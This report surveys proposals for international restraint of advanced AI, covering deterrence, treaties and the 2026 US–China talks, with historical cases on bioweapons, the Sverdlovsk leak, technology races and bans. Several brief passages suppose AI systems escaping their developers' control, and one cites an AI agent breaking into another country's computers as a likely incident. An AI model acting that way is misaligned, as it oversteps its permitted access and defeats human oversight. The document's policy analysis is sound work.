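In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to restrain one another even without a treaty. A country that tries to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it may lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the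 nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

A state worried about a rival's AI project would begin by spying on it. It might then secretly corrupt the model's training or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre or its power plant, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. In the worst case it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Ordinary AI services could continue as long as rivals did not mistake them for a bid for dominance. Each state capable of sabotage would, in effect, have a veto over the others' next step.

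Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They also reject a national project to monopolise superintelligence, because rivals could see its data centre from space and attack it. Burying the site would make construction take three to five times as long, giving rivals more time to interfere.

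Deterrence also has a verification problem, because a state must find a rival's project before it can sabotage it, and must judge when the work has become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on inspections, define the steps of escalation and place data centres far from cities. Scher and colleagues include sabotage and military attack in their treaty. The two approaches therefore overlap, but only the treaty sets a numerical limit that a government could know it was obeying.

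*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but unlikely to stop progress permanently. Threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. These are good reasons to regard deterrence as a way to gain time. Deterrence also gives states no shared test for deciding when the next step is safe.

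### Concentrated power and lost benefits

All these schemes would give someone a great deal of power. A single world laboratory would own the most capable AI, and the draft treaty would let two governments monitor chips and researchers everywhere. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that their consortium would be open to all countries and share its benefits, although only a select group could join the most sensitive research. Scher and colleagues argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could control superintelligence. They would limit abuse by keeping the agency's powers narrow and its work transparent.

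Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its developers can control it, but the treaty's own concentration of power could still do harm. Other countries could attend review conferences every three years and recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore their recommendations. A government could also use the search for forbidden research as an excuse to watch its critics.

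The halt would also lead to more deaths if more capable AI would have sped up medical research. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some benefits, markets would suffer and the United States would give up its lead. They would keep existing models available and encourage AI for particular uses such as drug discovery, which would preserve many of the benefits, though nobody knows how many discoveries depend on more general systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews many treaty proposals and suggests a milder one, in which auditors would examine models above a compute threshold and could have development paused. This proposal would sacrifice fewer benefits but rely more on tests that can detect danger in time.

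Another objection is that a short pause might be enough if AI systems could do much of the alignment research themselves. A team at Anthropic is working towards this, and OpenAI had a team doing the same before disbanding it. Scher and colleagues are not confident that it would work, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They would plan for a long halt that governments could end early, since a halt planned to be short might be hard to extend.

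### Political will and the talks of 2026

Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would accept their plan. Scher and colleagues admitted in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders believe that the chance of human extinction is even 10%. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, but is still fairly pessimistic about regulation, especially international regulation.

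TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that officials had held the first talks by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

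After the leaders met again that month, they announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The U.S. calls the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". The two official texts are otherwise similar (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to meet again in or by November.

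In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that before the channel can work, each government would have to make its own major companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. One likely example is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

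The United States and China had cooperated little on AI before 2026. TAG24 mentions one narrow commitment from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons.

The two governments have begun parts of stages 1 and 2 of the path that Scher and colleagues describe. They have agreed on a channel and further talks, but neither official text on the dialogue commits them to announce large training runs, register chips or admit inspectors.

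Each country also tries to keep its technology from the other. By May the White House had accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. The United States restricts exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. These export controls could one day help keep advanced AI from countries outside a treaty, but they do not limit what either country develops at home, and they give China more reason to build its own supply chain.

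## Why a sequence is hard to enforce across countries

An international agreement to develop AI in stages would face problems that have already affected agreements on other technologies. A government may break its promise in secret, or take risks because it is falling behind. A private laboratory may go ahead without asking any government.

### A treaty broken from the start

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best-documented case of large-scale secret violation. In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its programme to develop biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site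 inspections. The convention, which governments signed in April 1972 and which took effect in March 1975, has no inspectors, unlike nuclear safeguards.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites, some of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Seven or eight factories were kept ready for wartime and together could have begun producing thousands of tons of germs and toxins within a year of an order. Soviet scientists also tried to genetically engineer strains that could resist antibiotics and evade vaccines, though the weapons in stock in 1990 still contained ordinary strains.

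Distrust of the Americans was one motive for the Soviet biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the Soviet health minister's August 1972 visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. The minister complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued in secret, although the KGB's directors probably knew this was false. Another motive was domestic. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading scientists won support for genetic engineering by stressing its military uses.

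Until mid-1971, an American double agent fed the Soviet Union false reports that the United States was continuing a hidden biological weapons programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, thought these reports might have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with former officials that the reports had not affected the decision to expand. Either way, the United States really had stopped its programme but had no accepted way to prove it. Inspections would have helped it do so, as well as exposing countries that cheated.

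Other governments learned the full size of the Soviet bioweapons programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, when the violation had lasted seventeen years. Russia then agreed to let American and British visitors into its military sites, but talks on the visits failed in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

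Inspectors might well have missed much of this, because dangerous work can take place in ordinary-looking laboratories, as Drexler said when he argued against a ban on nanotechnology. But they would have had one very good opportunity to detect it.

### Fifteen years to establish a leak

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). People from the Soviet programme later explained that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the story became public.

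| Date | What outsiders heard |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | A Russian-language newspaper in West Germany reports a germ accident, without details |
| Early 1980 | Further reports mention anthrax and Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blames tainted meat |
| April 1988 | Soviet scientists present the meat explanation at meetings in the United States |
| May 1992 | Yeltsin says publicly that military work caused the outbreak |
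| June 1992 and August 1993 | A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson investigates in the city |
| November 1994 | The team publishes its evidence that the spores came from Compound 19 |
| 1998 | A Russian general responsible for biological defence again denies it |

Soviet secrecy only partly explains why this took so long. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak by 1980, but their evidence was circumstantial and partly second-hand. They had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. Meselson, who had helped investigate that charge, told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the meat explanation.

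Meselson changed his mind after he was able to work in Sverdlovsk. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families, and a list of the dead that the government had used to pay compensation. They identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. They knew both the home and workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, and could place 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

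The date was inferred from several victims, reservists who lived and worked elsewhere and had attended classes at an army base in the strip, starting on 2 April. The first recorded illness began on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and it seldom blew that way during the rest of the month.

The maps showed where the spores came from, but they did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, which allows defensive research. Meselson estimated that no more than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that a defensive laboratory might hold, though American intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds. Proof of the violation came from the admission and the defectors' accounts. If other countries had been entitled to send investigators in 1979, they could probably have traced the spores to their source within months, while the records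 and the patients were still there.

### When a lagging state cuts corners

Fear of a rival can lead a government to take risks it would otherwise avoid. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations suggested that it would not, but some still worried until the first test in 1945. The physicists had kept working partly because they feared that Germany was building a bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

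*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a mathematical model of two states racing to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period it has a fixed chance of rising to the next level, and it chooses whether to wait or to deploy the technology. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning, but at a greater risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

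The winner receives 0, the loser −*e*, and both receive −1 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between the states. Losing is therefore never as bad as a disaster, but a state may accept some chance of disaster to avoid losing.

In a simplified case, a state that is behind is certain to lose unless it deploys now. Deploying gives it a chance *w* of winning and a chance *d* of causing a disaster, and otherwise it still loses. Suppose winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*. Waiting is then worth −*e* and deploying is worth −*d* − (1 − *w* − *d*)*e*, so deploying is better if *e* is greater than *d*/(*w* + *d*). With a 10% risk of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, the state deploys if losing is more than 0.25 times as bad as a disaster. If its chance of winning is only 5%, losing has to be more than about 0.67 times as bad.

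The most dangerous laggard is therefore hostile and not very far behind. If it catches up, the shared risk may fall, because it can then get the same power from a version it understands better. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that deploys before catching up runs an 11% risk of disaster, but after catching up it could deploy an equally powerful version at a 1% risk. If the two states are less hostile, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits. Catching up then raises the risk, because both states now have a reason to deploy, whereas before at most one did.

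Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. The table shows a case where losing is 30% as bad as a disaster and one state starts a level ahead. The last column follows from the model's rules and the settings they chose for this case.

| Risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
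|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use their most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |

Reducing the risk of the powerful version from 22% to 16% would make a disaster about four times as likely, because both states would stop holding back. Reducing it further helps, since the states are already as reckless as they can be. But even when the risk is close to 5%, the lowest these settings allow, the race ends in disaster about 5% of the time, slightly more than the original 4%. This complicates the advice to develop safety technology first, because a partial safety measure may do harm if fear of an accident is the main thing restraining both sides. When the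 states are more hostile, they take the risk anyway, so safety research is more likely to help.

In this model, reducing enmity between states never raises the risk, which is a reason to prefer diplomacy over attempts to widen or narrow a rival's lead. But the model assumes that each state knows exactly how far the other has progressed. For much of the Second World War, the Americans did not know how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which rivals can and cannot see each other's abilities. Openness reduces the risk when it reveals that one state is far ahead, because the two then compete less, but raises it when it reveals that they are close, because they then cut back on safety. On balance, openness helps unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

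Inspectors who measured each country's progress could therefore make most races less dangerous, but they could make the few races where a narrow win takes everything more dangerous. Nobody has tested either model against a large set of real races, and the exact percentages depend on invented settings. The models are more useful for ruling out simple rules, such as the claim that close races are always the most dangerous.

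### One mistake among many

The more people or governments can act, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly decide to go ahead, even if none of them is hostile. Suppose ten laboratories in different countries could each release a self-spreading organism, and releasing it would be a mistake. Each laboratory studies the matter honestly and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

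Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They showed that well-meaning agents who each follow their own judgment will undertake such projects more often than is best for everyone, because whoever acts is likely to be the one who has most underestimated the harm. Their remedy is a principle of conformity, which discourages anyone from acting alone. In an Effective Altruism Forum entry, Schubert (2022) lists some ways to follow it: the group can decide together, members can talk before anyone acts, or each can defer to what the others believe.

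Requiring even one other laboratory to agree makes a large difference at first.

| Laboratories, each with a 5% chance of error | At least one goes ahead | At least two would go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

With fifty laboratories, requiring a second one to agree no longer gives much protection, because any laboratory that wants to go ahead can probably find another that agrees. Requiring a majority to agree would still be very safe.

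The calculation overstates the danger if the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten relied on one flawed study, for example, the chance of a release would be closer to 5% than to 40%. Conformity can also block good projects. If each laboratory had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, a rule that all ten must agree would block it 40% of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg themselves concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That is a good objection to using the principle everywhere, but a weaker one to using it for a release that nobody can undo, because people can reconsider a good project they have wrongly delayed.

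### Rules without penalties

Countries rarely have equally strict rules, and a weak rule in one country can be enough to let a forbidden experiment go ahead. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but did not make it a specific crime. Sandberg lists the case among enhancements that individuals carried out without state oversight.

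In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been punishable by up to seven years in prison in especially serious cases.

China therefore had a rule before the experiment but added a suitable penalty only afterward. Other countries could do nothing within China except object, and the new Chinese law does not stop anyone from repeating the experiment in a country that still has only guidelines. A treaty on embryo editing, or another risky technology, would have to get every government to forbid the work, give someone the power to check laboratories beforehand, and set a penalty that a determined scientist would take seriously.

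### When limits have held

Some limits have worked despite these problems, although none of the past bans Sandberg reviewed was completely effective. He concludes that bans can succeed when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, have strong reasons to want it, and answer to many different authorities.

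His examples include the ban on laser weapons designed to blind people, which largely held, and the American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, which largely failed.

| Condition | Blinding laser weapons | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Large, visible infrastructure or obvious use | No large plants, but soldiers' injuries would reveal use in war | Neither, since anyone with a computer can copy and run the code |
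| Low demand | Yes | No, since businesses and private users wanted it |
| A single point of decision and enforcement | No, since each government decides for itself | Only for exports from the United States |

Governments adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had used one in battle. The Red Cross called it the first such ban since 1868, when governments forbade exploding bullets. Interest in blinding lasers appears to have stayed low, but armies have developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind sensors, which may partly avoid the ban.

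American export controls failed to contain encryption. Officials could control what a company shipped abroad, but they had no power over foreign programmers, and code crosses borders easily. Supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer.

The two cases fit Sandberg's conditions, but they don't show that each condition matters equally. The laser ban held with no large plants to watch and no central authority, so low demand may be enough alone. The ban on cloning human babies, which Sandberg also attributes to low demand, supports this. But a ban on something few people want is a weak test of enforcement. Armies have many other ways to disable a soldier, and nobody knows whether the laser protocol would survive a war in which blinding lasers gave one side a real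 advantage. The protocol may also have helped keep demand low by making the weapons disreputable.

A single point of enforcement can restrain an activity even when many people want it. In 2006 the United States stopped its banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Determined gamblers found ways round this, but the law prevented a large online market aimed at Americans from growing. Proposals to verify AI treaties through the few companies that make advanced chips rely on the same idea. Chips and data centres meet Sandberg's first condition fairly well, but demand for AI is enormous, and rival governments would have to share control of enforcement.

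Sandberg also observes that bans affect research and business more than the technology itself. Researchers usually work openly and need grants, and companies avoid lawsuits, while criminals already break the law. A ban may therefore slow a technology while it still needs many skilled people, but lose its effect once a small group can build it. He expects somebody to develop cheap and deadly technologies sooner or later, even if they are illegal.

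### The case for global policing

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 Leo Szilard had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have eliminated those materials or kept the method secret for long, and a very small number of people willing to use it could have destroyed many cities. Bostrom considers it a matter of luck that a real bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

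Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, and no institution can reliably make governments cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade.

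Bostrom argues that different dangers need different remedies. A cheap weapon that anyone can make requires policing individuals. A weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first requires an authority above states, since domestic policing would not restrain governments. Changing people's motives would help little against the first danger. Bostrom roughly estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because in many cases those who remained would be enough to cause it.

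He describes how extreme the policing might have to be, with everyone wearing a tag around the neck that contains cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings as they arrive, and officers would intervene when it detected suspicious activity. He calculates that governments could watch the whole world for about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Such a system might have to exist before the dangerous invention does, because negotiations between governments can take decades and the time between recognising the danger and needing the protection could be very short.

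Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody can be confident that it is false. He also concedes that universal surveillance could protect a tyranny from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival society left to show a better way. He deliberately does not judge whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that global policing could increase the danger it is meant to remove, because he thinks totalitarian rule is an important reason why some people come to want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese novel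 who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father, so the claim needs better evidence than he gives.

The Soviet Union is a stronger reason for concern, because it watched its citizens closely and used that power to hide its weapons programme from the rest of the world and the cause of an epidemic from the people of Sverdlovsk. Such policing can stop individuals from doing something while leaving the government free to do it. Bostrom proposes adding global governance, but whoever controls that might also be free to do what they forbid others to do.

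Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies and their connections in advance, so that governments could steer research away from the dangerous ones and would need less surveillance later. But a hostile group could also use a good map to find those technologies. Bostrom suggests narrower measures that partly avoid this problem, such as background checks for people who work in certain biological laboratories. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Governments could then enforce limits on one dangerous ability through those companies, without putting a camera on everyone, but only while the machines remained hard to build.
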